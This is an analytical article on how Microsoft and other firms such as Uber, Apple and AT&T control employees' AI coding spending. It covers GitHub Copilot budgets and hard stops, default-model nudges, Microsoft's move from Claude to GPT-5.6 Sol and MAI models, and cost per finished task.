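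In his most exact statement, Nadella said that the "marginal cost of productivity improvement" must equal the marginal cost of a token, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*. He almost certainly meant the marginal *value* of the improvement. 听雨 translates it that way into Chinese, and the summary published with the interview transcript also compares the cost of tokens with their value.

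Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of use, so the test applies to the last tokens an engineer buys. Suppose an hour of an engineer's time is worth $100. The first $100 of tokens in a month saves five hours, the next $100 saves one hour, and a third $100 saves ten minutes. The full $300 saves about $617 worth of time, but the third $100 saves only $17 worth, so by Nadella's standard the engineer should have stopped at $200. Bosworth's star engineer could be very productive on average and still fail this test on the last few thousand dollars.

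Much of Parikh's August memo follows the same reasoning. His phrase "more impact per token" is a looser version of Nadella's standard because it refers to the average token rather than the last one. Both men rejected tokenmaxxing without asking for less AI use. Nadella expects developers to oversee hundreds or thousands of agents, which would require far more tokens than they use now.

Nadella did not mention the coming division budgets in his published remarks. The budgets began in July, at the start of Microsoft's new fiscal year, so managers may already have been preparing them when he spoke. 听雨 presents the memo as turning Nadella's podcast comments into policy two months later. The timing fits, but the budgets could equally have come from ordinary annual planning, and Nadella may have been voicing a concern that his finance staff had already raised privately.

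His advice about frontier models is harder to reconcile with the memo. An engineer who followed it in June would have let auto mode choose the model, and would often have got a small one for a small job. In the memo, Parikh asked engineers to use OpenAI's top model for nearly everything. Both instructions can make economic sense only if Sol is cheap enough for routine work.

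## How budgets and usage dashboards limit spending

Microsoft's spending targets for its divisions began in July 2026, but the company did not publish the amounts. The guidelines quoted by TechRadar set no limit for individuals. An engineer who spends $5,000 in a month can see that figure but can't tell whether the division is over its target.

In late August, Microsoft said its tool for tracking individual employees' AI spending was still in early testing, according to TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026).

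The biggest reported change since then is a cut in projected spending on Anthropic's technology. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* cites an October report from The Information that Microsoft had been on course to spend $1 billion on internal use of the technology in 2026, and had cut that projection by a third. The lower figure is still about $3,000 a year for each of Microsoft's 223,000 employees. A spokesperson said the company had been directing staff to GitHub Copilot, but that engineers were free to pick other models. The saving therefore seems to have come from persuasion and cancelled licences rather than from a cap. In November, Holmes's *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs* reported plans for a cost-saving system in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but the system is for customers and does not limit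 staff spending. As of early December, nobody had reported a personal cap at Microsoft or the value of any division's target.

Microsoft's internal Copilot settings are not public, but GitHub publishes the settings it offers to other companies, which range from showing people their bill to blocking further use. Microsoft may use some of these settings or its own system.

### What Copilot counts

GitHub charges companies for Copilot partly by licence and partly by use. A Copilot Business licence costs $19 a month and a Copilot Enterprise licence $39. Each includes AI credits worth as much as the licence costs, at one cent per credit, and all of a company's licences share one pool of credits. Once the pool is empty, the company pays one cent for each further credit. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* calls this metered usage.

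The pool is small for agent users. An engineer who spends $330 a month, as in the worked example with caching, would use up a $39 share in less than four days, so nearly all of that engineer's spending would be metered.

Most of GitHub's budgets cap only metered charges, but they are easy to mistake for caps on the whole bill. In GitHub's example, a company pays $7,600 a month for 400 Business licences and sets a company-wide budget of $5,000, so its maximum bill is $12,600.

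When an engineer sends Copilot a request, the software first checks the engineer's personal budget, if there is one, and refuses the request if that budget is used up. Otherwise, it looks for credits in the pool. If the pool is empty, it checks the budget of the engineer's cost centre, a group whose spending the company tracks together. A Microsoft division could be a cost centre. If the engineer doesn't belong to one, Copilot checks the budget of the organization that supplied the licence or, if there isn't one, the whole company's budget.

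### Showing people the bill

The weakest control is showing people what they spend. Until July 2026, Copilot's usage page showed consumption only as a percentage of a personal budget, so users without a budget learned nothing from it. They can now see how many credits they have used in the current billing cycle, according to GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026). GitHub made the change the same month Microsoft's division targets began, but made it for all business customers, so the timing may be a coincidence.

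A visible bill helps people who were wasting money without knowing it. An engineer who learns that one rambling session cost $40 can start a new session for the next task. But the engineer sees the cost only after spending the money, and the figure doesn't show whether the result was worth $40. People who aren't paying may also ignore the figure. Worse, they may treat it as a score, as happened with the leaderboards, or spend up to what they believe is normal.

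### Charging the team

A company can also charge each team for the tokens it uses. The bill then goes to a manager who could spend the money on other things and has some idea of what the work is worth. Microsoft's division targets look like a version of this, but the published excerpts don't show whether the cost of tokens comes out of a division's budget. If Microsoft only compares a division's total with its target, a manager who overspends may have to explain why but lose no budget.

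By default, Copilot's code reviews count against the quota of the licensed employee whom GitHub associates with the request. Since October 2026, companies have been able to charge the reviews to a cost centre instead, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). This option makes sense because a review mostly benefits the team, and an engineer with a tight personal allowance has a reason to skip it.

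The accounting can also go wrong when an employee has Copilot licences from several organizations within a company. GitHub bills the seat to one of those organizations, chosen at random each billing cycle, so an engineer's spending could count against one budget in September and another in October. GitHub recommends giving each person a single licence or assigning people directly to cost centres.

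Team budgets also have a long-standing problem, which is that managers may spend whatever is left at the end of the year because finishing well under budget could mean a smaller budget the next year. If Microsoft's targets are annual and depend on past use, a whole division with money left in June could start tokenmaxxing, running its agents on unneeded tasks to use up the budget. Nobody has reported this at Microsoft, but it is too early for it to have shown up.

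The company could avoid rewarding past spending by setting targets from a forecast. But only 11 percent of the nearly 400 businesses in a recent survey could forecast their AI spending accurately, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Kanchwala cites. Copying other companies wouldn't help much either, because their spending varies so widely. The median US company spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July, while the median among the heaviest-spending 1 percent was $7,400.

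### Alerts, and the switch that turns them into limits

GitHub can send alerts when spending reaches 75, 90 and 100 percent of a budget. By default they go to account owners and billing managers, according to GitHub's *Budgets and alerts*, so an engineer whose agents are using up the budget may not receive one. GitHub also warns customers not to rely on alerts for personal budgets, because those alerts aren't consistently available.

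Budgets for cost centres, organizations and whole companies stop usage at 100 percent only if the setting "Stop usage when budget limit is reached" is on. It is off by default. Otherwise, Copilot keeps working and the charges keep growing. GitHub's *Getting started with budget controls* describes limits without the setting as "alerts only, not guardrails" and advises customers to enable it every time. In its instructions for setting up budgets, however, GitHub treats monitoring without blocking as a reasonable preference. The right choice depends on whether a company would rather risk an unexpected bill or a team being unable to use its tools.

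Suppose a division has 100 engineers with Enterprise licences and a monthly budget of $40,000 for metered use. In a normal month, 95 of them use $300 of credits each and the other five use $2,500 each, for a total of $41,000. The pool covers $3,900, leaving $37,100 in metered charges, which is within the budget. The next month, one of the five leaves a group of agents running and uses credits at a rate of $10,000 a month. The table shows the result under three settings, assuming everyone's use is spread evenly over 30 days.

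| Setting | Who loses access | The division's bill, licences included |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | Nobody | $48,500 |
| Hard stop on the division's budget | All 100 engineers, on day 28 | $43,900 |
| Hard stop at $3,000 for each person | One engineer, after day 9 | $41,500 |

The alerts don't help much here. The 75 percent alert arrives around day 21 in the expensive month and around day 25 in a normal month, and the 90 percent alert arrives in both. A manager who is used to getting these emails every month for no good reason could easily ignore the one that matters. Even if the manager responds to the first alert at once, the engineer has already spent about $7,000.

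A new budget counts only metered use after it is created, so a company that sets one mid-month can exceed the intended amount that month, even with the stop setting on.

### Hard stops and exceptions

Personal budgets always block further use when they run out, and companies can't turn this off. A company can set one default for everyone, a different default for each cost centre, and individual budgets for particular people. The most specific budget applies. GitHub's example is $20 per engineer and $5 per marketing employee, which would be very tight by Microsoft's standards.

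A blocked user can't use any Copilot feature that consumes credits until the next billing cycle or until an administrator raises the budget. Copilot doesn't switch them to a cheaper model, but it still offers completions as they type, because these use no credits. In the example, the engineer with the $3,000 limit would lose Copilot's agents for three weeks. This would prevent wasted spending if the agents were making no progress, but it would interrupt an important migration if they were halfway through one.

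The division-wide stop is cruder because it blocks 99 people who did nothing unusual, at the end of the month, when many of them may have deadlines. A careful team could also lose its tools because a careless one spent the division's budget.

People can also be blocked when they seem to have money left. Copilot enforces whichever budget runs out first, so an engineer with $5 of personal budget left is blocked after spending $1 if that is all the company has left. Raising the division's budget does not unblock someone who has reached a personal limit. GitHub's *Optimizing your budget configuration* says mismatches between personal and shared budgets are the most common cause of unexpected blocking. It tells companies to add up all the personal limits, subtract the pool, and make sure the shared budgets can cover the rest.

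That advice is hard to follow in the example. One hundred personal limits of $3,000 permit $300,000 of use, so the shared budget would need to be $296,100, more than seven times what the division planned to spend. A budget that large would never block anyone unexpectedly, but it would hardly control the division's spending. Lower personal limits would bring the required budget closer to the planned spending but block more of the heavy users. It is probably more practical to accept some risk of blocking and have somebody available to deal with it.

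GitHub suggests setting a general limit for most people and allowing exceptions, either higher individual limits for those who regularly need them or temporary increases for work such as a migration. Unlike an alert or a dashboard, an exception request lets a manager ask what a large expense is for before the engineer spends the money. However, whoever reviews the request has to understand it and answer quickly. If approval takes two days, the engineer may lose two days of work worth more than the tokens. If managers approve every request, the limit adds paperwork without saving any money.

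GitHub allows at most 10,000 budgets per account, so Microsoft could not set a separate budget for each of its 223,000 employees from a single account. It would have to rely on defaults for most of them.

Strict limits can discourage useful experiments. An engineer with $200 left will probably save it for routine work that an agent will likely finish, rather than try a new way of testing the whole codebase that has a one-in-five chance of working. The engineer may not ask for an exception either, because it is hard to justify more spending on something that will probably fail. Sanfilippo (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft who previously worked at Microsoft for 14 years, warns that uniform caps can reduce the productivity gains from Copilot. He recommends continual monitoring and training people to use Copilot efficiently. His argument is plausible, but the loss is difficult to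 measure because nobody records the experiments that engineers decide not to try.

### Limits at other companies

A budget can run out quickly when it assumes the wrong number of users, as Uber's did. TNW's *Microsoft’s quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI* reports that Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April that the company had used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months. Gergely Orosz wrote on April 16 that it took three months. Only three and a half months of the year had passed by then, so "four months" must be rounded up if the budget followed the calendar year.

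Much of the overspending may have come from ordinary adoption rather than tokenmaxxing. By March, the share of Uber's roughly 5,000 engineers who used Claude Code had risen from 32 to 84 percent. If Uber had budgeted for 32 percent all year and got 84 percent from the first day, the money would have lasted about four and a half months, even with no increase in spending per user. Uber hasn't published the assumptions behind its budget.

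Individual engineers at Uber were spending between $500 and $2,000 a month, so the company's monthly cap of $1,500 would restrain the heaviest users without affecting many others. If all 4,200 or so Claude Code users reached the cap, Uber would still pay $6.3 million a month.

In October, Apple lowered the daily AI spending cap for some engineers from $300 to $200, and it was planning further cuts for some teams, perhaps to $100. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026) carries the original Bloomberg report, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the change. Some teams have a daily limit of $25, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026), and Apple is encouraging employees to use cheaper models or AI that runs on their own devices.

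At $200 a day, an employee could spend $4,200 over a month of 21 working days, nearly three times Uber's cap. Even $100 a day would allow $2,100 a month. The cut matters mainly to engineers who run many agents at once, since $200 would pay for more than 60 sessions a day like the one in the worked example. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers use around $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000.

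With a daily cap, an engineer who runs out only has to wait until the next day, whereas a monthly budget can run out on day 9. But engineers can't save unused budget for a large job. Someone who spends $20 on each of 20 days and then needs $600 for a migration would use $1,000 in the month, well under Uber's limit, but would still hit Apple's daily cap. Apple makes exceptions for heavier users, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Cuts Employee AI Budgets, With Further Reductions Planned [Report]*, which should help if approvals are quick.

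AT&T has tried to make requests cheaper by routing, which means sending each one to a less expensive model when that model can probably handle it. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* that this cut the cost of coding and other advanced tasks by up to 56 percent, with a 2 percent drop in quality. The average saving was smaller, since 56 percent is the maximum. AT&T also wants open-source models to handle 60 to 70 percent of queries, up from 40 percent. Blake names no source for these figures and doesn't explain how AT&T measured quality.

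A small drop in quality can cancel a large saving on tokens. A 56 percent cut would save $1.76 on the $3.15 session. Suppose lower quality causes two more sessions in every hundred to fail, and an engineer spends half an hour repairing each one at $100 an hour. The repairs would cost an average of $1 per session, so routing would still save money. If each repair took an hour, the average would be $2, and AT&T would lose money. The company has presumably done this calculation with better numbers, but it hasn't published them.

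Blake presents AT&T as an example of "routing rather than restricting", but in June *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) listed it with Meta and Uber among the companies capping employees' AI use. Both accounts could be right, since a company can route requests and also cap use. It would then be hard to tell how much of any fall in AT&T's total bill came from routing.

The best figures for Meta are on which tools employees use. The number using Claude Code fell from roughly 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000, according to The Information's report, as relayed by Kanchwala, mostly because Meta nudged people towards Muse Code, its own competitor to Claude Code, and MetaCode, an internal tool. This may have reduced Meta's payments to Anthropic without reducing the number of tokens its engineers used. Meta would still have to pay to run its own models, so it wouldn't save the full amount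 it stopped paying Anthropic.

Reports about Amazon are vaguer. TNW lists it among companies that have introduced "some form of AI usage throttling or spending visibility", which could mean anything from a dashboard to a hard limit. Constantin mentions only that Amazon dropped its usage ranking. Dropping the ranking can lower spending by removing a reward for heavy use, but it doesn't set a limit.

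TechRadar reports that Amazon also spent $1.8 million, far more than planned, on an internal system that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author details with product listings. A cap on each employee's spending might not have caught this. In GitHub's guidance, *Managing AI credits*, Chiu (2026) writes that individual behaviour, rather than automated workloads, drives Copilot use. That may be true of Copilot, but a company that watches only its engineers' personal spending could miss a system that runs unattended overnight, which needs its own budget and owner.

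### Works councils in Germany

Personal dashboards and personal limits both require the employer to track each employee's usage. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a right of co-determination over technical devices capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. Microsoft would therefore need an agreement with the works council before introducing its tracking tool at a German site that has one. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

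According to TNW, Germany's Federal Labour Court has since 1975 applied the rule to any system an employer could use for monitoring, whatever the system's purpose. Even spreadsheets and calendars have fallen under it.

A personal spending dashboard almost certainly qualifies. It links a named employee to an amount of AI use, and a manager could draw conclusions about how that person works. A promise that Microsoft only wants to control costs wouldn't change this. Showing each figure only to the employee probably wouldn't either, because the company would still hold the records. Companies that use GitHub's tools can examine each user's consumption and export the data. A personal hard stop raises the same issue, since the software has to track a person's spending to block them at $3,000.

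The division targets are easier to apply because Microsoft needs only a total to check them. However, the total has to cover enough people that no one can work out an individual's spending from it. If two members of a three-person team are on holiday all month, the team's total is the third member's spending.

TNW says Microsoft would have to deal with the rule, but does not report a dispute. An agreement could settle who sees the figures and how long the company keeps them, and forbid managers to use them in performance reviews. That would protect employees' privacy and might also save Microsoft money, since the engineer who used tokens on unwanted prototypes did so for fear of seeming to use too little AI.

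## How the default model steers engineers, and which models came before

A company can also influence what its engineers spend by setting their default model, without tracking any of them. In August 2026, Microsoft made GPT-5.6 Sol the default for its engineers using GitHub Copilot, while keeping the other models in the menu.

A default mostly affects people who have no strong preference. Suppose a division has 100 engineers, of whom 20 insist on Claude, 10 insist on Sol and 70 use the default. Switching the default from Claude to Sol raises the number using Sol from 10 to 80, and the 20 who insist on Claude can still use it.

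An engineer can switch models in a few seconds, but choosing a good one takes much longer, because it requires trying several on similar work and the results vary from run to run. Switching halfway through a job also costs money, since the new model can't use the old one's cache. In the worked session, if the engineer switched at the 21st of the 40 calls, 80,000 tokens would be billed at full price. The input for that call would cost 40 cents instead of about 5, assuming both models had the same prices.

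Parikh's request that engineers nearly always stay with Sol adds some pressure. An engineer who regularly picks Claude goes against an executive vice president's wishes, though no report mentions a penalty. The request may also persuade engineers because they can reasonably assume that CoreAI, which runs Copilot, compared the models before choosing one.

### How strong defaults are

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would choose an option anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 75 percent. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation,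 which is how Parikh presented Sol.

Some of the best evidence on defaults comes from workplaces. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86 percent among people hired after the change and 49 percent among those hired in the year before it. A default model may have a weaker effect, because engineers see its work every day and have many chances to get annoyed with it, whereas employees can make a retirement plan choice once and forget about it.

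Office heating is a closer comparison. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, found that lowering the default by 1°C lowered the temperature people chose by 0.38°C on average. A 2°C cut had a smaller effect than a 1°C cut, presumably because more people felt cold enough to change the setting. This may be a reason to make a flagship model the default. If Parikh had picked a small, cheap model that often failed, more engineers would probably have switched away, some of them to the most expensive model available.

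In *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, Egebark and Ekström (2016) report an experiment at a Swedish university. A campaign asking people to print less had no effect, but making double-sided printing the default cut paper use by 15 percent. A memo from a senior executive probably carries more weight than a campaign about paper, but I still expect the default in the model menu to change more behaviour than the memo's sentence about tokenmaxxing.

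Publication bias is a problem for this research, because journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect. In *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies of nudges, which include defaults. Correcting for the bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. Nudges vary so much that their average effect is a poor guide to any one type, and the pension result is too large to dismiss, but 0.68 is probably too high an estimate for defaults.

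Microsoft has published no figures on how many engineers switch away from Sol. That number could be misleading, because the heaviest users may be the most likely to have a favourite model. In the thermostat study, the default had less effect on people who had often adjusted their heating before the experiment. In the earlier example of 100 engineers, five spend $2,500 a month each and the other 95 spend $300 each. If only those five switch back to Claude, 95 percent of the engineers stay on Sol, but they account for only about 70 percent of the spending.

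### Fixed defaults and routing

A fixed default, like the one in Parikh's memo, sends every task to the same model until the user picks another, while a router, like Copilot's auto mode, chooses a model for each task.

Automatic model selection can work much like a fixed default in practice. When Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code in September 2025, it chose among Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and others for free users, but paying users would "primarily rely on Claude Sonnet 4", according to The Verge's *Microsoft favors Anthropic over OpenAI for Visual Studio Code*.

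Microsoft's security system MDASH uses routing more fully. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, describes it in a July 29 post, *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*. A small in-house model handles up to 90 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10 percent (Suleyman, 2026). If the small model cost a tenth as much per task, this split would cost 19 percent as much as using GPT-5.4 for everything.

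In the same post, Suleyman wrote that most tasks don't need a general-purpose frontier model. Less than a week later, Parikh asked engineers to use one for nearly everything. The two positions can be reconciled because Suleyman was mainly discussing product features, which receive millions of similar requests, so his team can train a small model for them and measure how well it does. Engineers' requests vary much more, and a router has to estimate how hard a fault is before anyone has found its cause. A wrong estimate leads to either failed work or a switch of models mid-session, which loses the cache.

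Still, a good router would probably cost less than a fixed default, since some of engineers' requests are simple. Microsoft seems to agree, at least for its customers. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company promoted model routing and cheaper coding models at its Ignite conference in November.

### From Claude to Sol

Sol replaced a series of earlier preferences, and Microsoft often preferred different companies' models in different products at the same time.

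| Date | Where | Microsoft's choice |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | GitHub Copilot, for its own developers | Recommends Claude Sonnet 4 |
| September 2025 | Visual Studio Code | Automatic selection favours Claude Sonnet 4 for paying users |
| January 2026 | Internal coding tools | Encourages thousands of employees to try Claude Code |
| May 2026 | Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint | Makes Claude the default |
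| June 30, 2026 | Experiences and Devices division | Deadline for engineers to stop using Claude Code |
| July 2026 | Some features of Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot | Moves tasks to its own MAI models |
| July 9, 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Names GPT-5.6 the preferred model |
| Early August 2026 | GitHub Copilot, for its own engineers | Makes GPT-5.6 Sol the default |

Liuson made the 2025 recommendation in the same month that she told managers AI use was no longer optional. She wrote in an internal email that the choice of Claude Sonnet 4 was based on "internal benchmarks". GPT-5 came out later that summer, but The Verge understood in September that the advice had not changed.

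Customers got a different default. On June 25, 2025, Microsoft moved Copilot in Visual Studio from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, and offered Claude Sonnet 4 as an alternative. Microsoft's *Better Models, Smarter Defaults* (2025) cites speed, quality and efficiency as reasons for the change. A customer default has to be affordable for everyone who never changes it, whereas Liuson could recommend whatever did best in tests. By August 2026, Microsoft was applying a similar affordability standard to its own staff.

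### The Claude Code trial

Liuson had recommended an Anthropic model inside Microsoft's tool, and Microsoft then let employees use Anthropic's own tool as well. In January 2026, Microsoft was encouraging thousands of them to use Claude Code, according to Digitpatrox's *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*, a repost of an article from The Verge. Parikh's CoreAI group had already been testing it for months. Microsoft had just asked staff in Experiences and Devices, the division responsible for Windows, Office and Surface, to install it, and had encouraged designers and project managers who had never programmed to build prototypes with it.

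Microsoft expected software engineers to use both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot and report how they compared. Frank Shaw, the company's communications chief, said that companies regularly try competing products and that OpenAI remained Microsoft's main supplier of frontier models. But this was a large trial for market research, and The Verge thought Microsoft might eventually sell Claude Code to its cloud customers.

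About four months later, Microsoft cancelled most of the licences in Experiences and Devices. Fortune (2026) treats this as a cost problem and suggests the tool had become too popular. TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* points to Microsoft's ownership of GitHub, which lets it shape Copilot's command-line tool to its own needs.

The cost explanation fits the timing. The June 30 deadline was the last day of Microsoft's fiscal year, and the division budgets began the next day. Suleyman also told Bloomberg in early June that Anthropic was "extremely expensive" and that Microsoft wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what it paid the company, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. He had just announced seven competing models and had an interest in promoting them, but he probably didn't make up the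 high cost.

Microsoft's wish to improve Copilot explains the withdrawal of Claude Code better than cost does. Engineers could still choose Claude models in Copilot's command-line tool, and Microsoft presumably still had to pay for that use. If cost had been the only concern, restricting the expensive models would have been more direct. Moving engineers to Copilot also gave GitHub thousands of demanding users who could report its faults to colleagues.

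Both motives were probably real. The withdrawal also made the August default affect more engineers, whether or not anyone planned it. Copilot defaults didn't affect engineers using Claude Code, but once those engineers had moved to Copilot, Microsoft could change the model most of them used by changing one setting.

### Changing preferences in Microsoft 365

In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Microsoft's Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, an idea he says was "heresy" at the time. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays this account from The Information. Copilot now uses a router that can send each task to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

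Claude arrived in September 2025, and in January 2026 Microsoft described it as "enabled by default" for most business customers outside Europe. This meant only that their employees could choose Claude without an administrator turning it on. OpenAI's GPT models remained the default, as Berry (2026) points out in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude*. Claude became the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May, and two months later Microsoft named GPT-5.6 its preferred model across the office apps. IDM notes that Microsoft did not say whether this reversed the May defaults.

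Administrators also have default settings. When GPT-5.6 arrived, Microsoft planned to offer versions that OpenAI runs itself, as well as those on Microsoft's own servers. The setting that allowed the OpenAI-run versions was off on July 9 but due to turn on automatically on July 24 unless an administrator opted out, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026).

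### The MAI models

Microsoft could also have chosen one of its own models as the August default. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* that the company announced seven MAI models in early June, including MAI-Thinking-1, a mid-sized reasoning model that matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding in blind tests.

In July, Bloomberg reported that MAI models were handling "tens of thousands of prompts" in products such as Excel and Outlook that had previously gone to outside models. Copilot processes many millions of prompts a week, so if Bloomberg's figure was also weekly, it was at most a few percent of the total. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic, and that Microsoft used its own models where cost or rules about where data is stored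 favoured them. According to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*, Nadella later said early results were promising in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook, and that Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next.

Suleyman claims that the new models cut computing costs by 50 to 90 percent in many cases. His coding example is MAI-Code-1-Flash, which millions of developers had used in GitHub since June. Users accepted its code 10 percent more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and it used 10 percent fewer tokens in the median case. But those two competitors are small models, so the comparison doesn't show that MAI-Code-1-Flash could replace Sol. A version trained for Excel came close to GPT-5.6, but only on the most common tasks.

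On October 15, Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had trained a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report. The model, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and uses 80 billion of them at a time.

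A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into a useful assistant or coding agent. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, explains that Suleyman's comparison used private tests of prediction and that MAI-Base-2 was still in that further training. Even if Suleyman was right, engineers could not have used MAI-Base-2 in place of Sol that month.

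Suleyman made a more modest claim in November, after OpenAI proposed a common test of how well models predict text. He reported a score of 0.819, where lower is better, and said this put the model "in the same ballpark" as Sol's base model (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. OpenAI chose the test material, which may have favoured its own models, but the November result is still better evidence than the October claim because it is a score on a known test.

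Microsoft released MAI Code 2, a more direct competitor to Sol, on November 17 and added it to GitHub Copilot the same day. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), it reaches 98 percent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol, a later OpenAI model, at about 40 percent of the price. 송 (2026) points out in *코파일럿 MAI Code 2* that the price comparison uses a discounted rate. The price advantage will shrink if the discount ends.

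### Whether Sol is still the default

As of early December 2026, Microsoft had not said publicly whether GPT-5.6 Sol was still its engineers' default. GPT-6.1 Sol became available in Copilot on September 29. GitHub (2026) reported that in early testing it used noticeably fewer tokens and steps than earlier models in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families. The announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's internal settings.

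Microsoft has probably replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the default or soon will. Parikh promised to revise the default as models changed, and a newer model that needs fewer tokens is the kind of change he meant, provided its price per token isn't much higher. GitHub also removes old models from Copilot quickly. It scheduled ten for retirement between November 16 and December 18, including one of Microsoft's own, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. MAI Code 2 is another possible successor, and Microsoft would obviously benefit from showing customers that its own engineers use it.

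## What GPT-5.6 Sol costs for each finished task

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models, and in July 2026 its tokens cost as much as those of GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. TNW and TechRadar both described Sol, Microsoft's new default, as a cheaper OpenAI model. That can still be true if Sol needs fewer tokens or attempts than the model an engineer would otherwise have used.

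The table gives July's list prices per million tokens for the GPT-5.6 family and the main Claude models in Copilot. The last column shows what the 40-call session from earlier sections would cost at those prices, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens. The cost includes the 25 percent surcharge that OpenAI and Anthropic add for writing new input to the cache.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | 40-call session |
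|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30 | $3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15 | $1.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6 | $0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50 | $6.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25 | $3.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15 | $1.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10 | $1.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5 | $0.63 |

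The GPT-5.6 prices come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), and most of the Claude prices come from the June edition of GitHub's *How model pricing works*. According to GitHub (2026), Fable 5 joined Copilot in June at Anthropic's list price. The technology publication Every pointed out that Sonnet 5's price was an introductory offer.

At these prices, the only Claude model that Sol undercuts is Fable 5. On July 30, a few days before Parikh's memo, OpenAI cut Terra's prices by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent but left Sol's unchanged, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026). Tokens for Sol, the model Parikh had picked, then cost 25 times as much as Luna's. At the new prices, the session cost $1.33 with Terra and 13 cents with Luna.

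### Paying for failed attempts

A price list doesn't show how many tokens a model needs or how often it fails. Cost per finished task includes both:

Cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × average price per token) ÷ success rate

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate accounts for retries. If a model succeeds 80 percent of the time and attempts are independent, 100 attempts finish 80 tasks on average, so each finished task costs as much as 1.25 attempts. At a 50 percent success rate, it costs as much as two. A model whose tokens are twice the price is therefore cheaper per finished task if it succeeds equally often with less than half the tokens per attempt, or if it uses the same number and succeeds more than twice as often.

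In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, recommends a broader version that adds the time employees spend on review and rework. OpenAI sells expensive models and benefits when customers look past token prices, but the arithmetic is sound.

A test from July shows that the model with the more expensive tokens can cost either more or less for each finished task. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, whose tokens cost a third less, over 150 runs in Copilot at Copilot's prices.

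| Work | Model | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code upgrades | Sonnet 4.6 | $0.55 | 60% | $0.92 |
| Code upgrades | Sonnet 5 | $2.01 | 100% | $2.01 |
| Architecture | Sonnet 4.6 | $0.54 | 75% | $0.72 |
| Architecture | Sonnet 5 | $0.47 | 75% | $0.63 |

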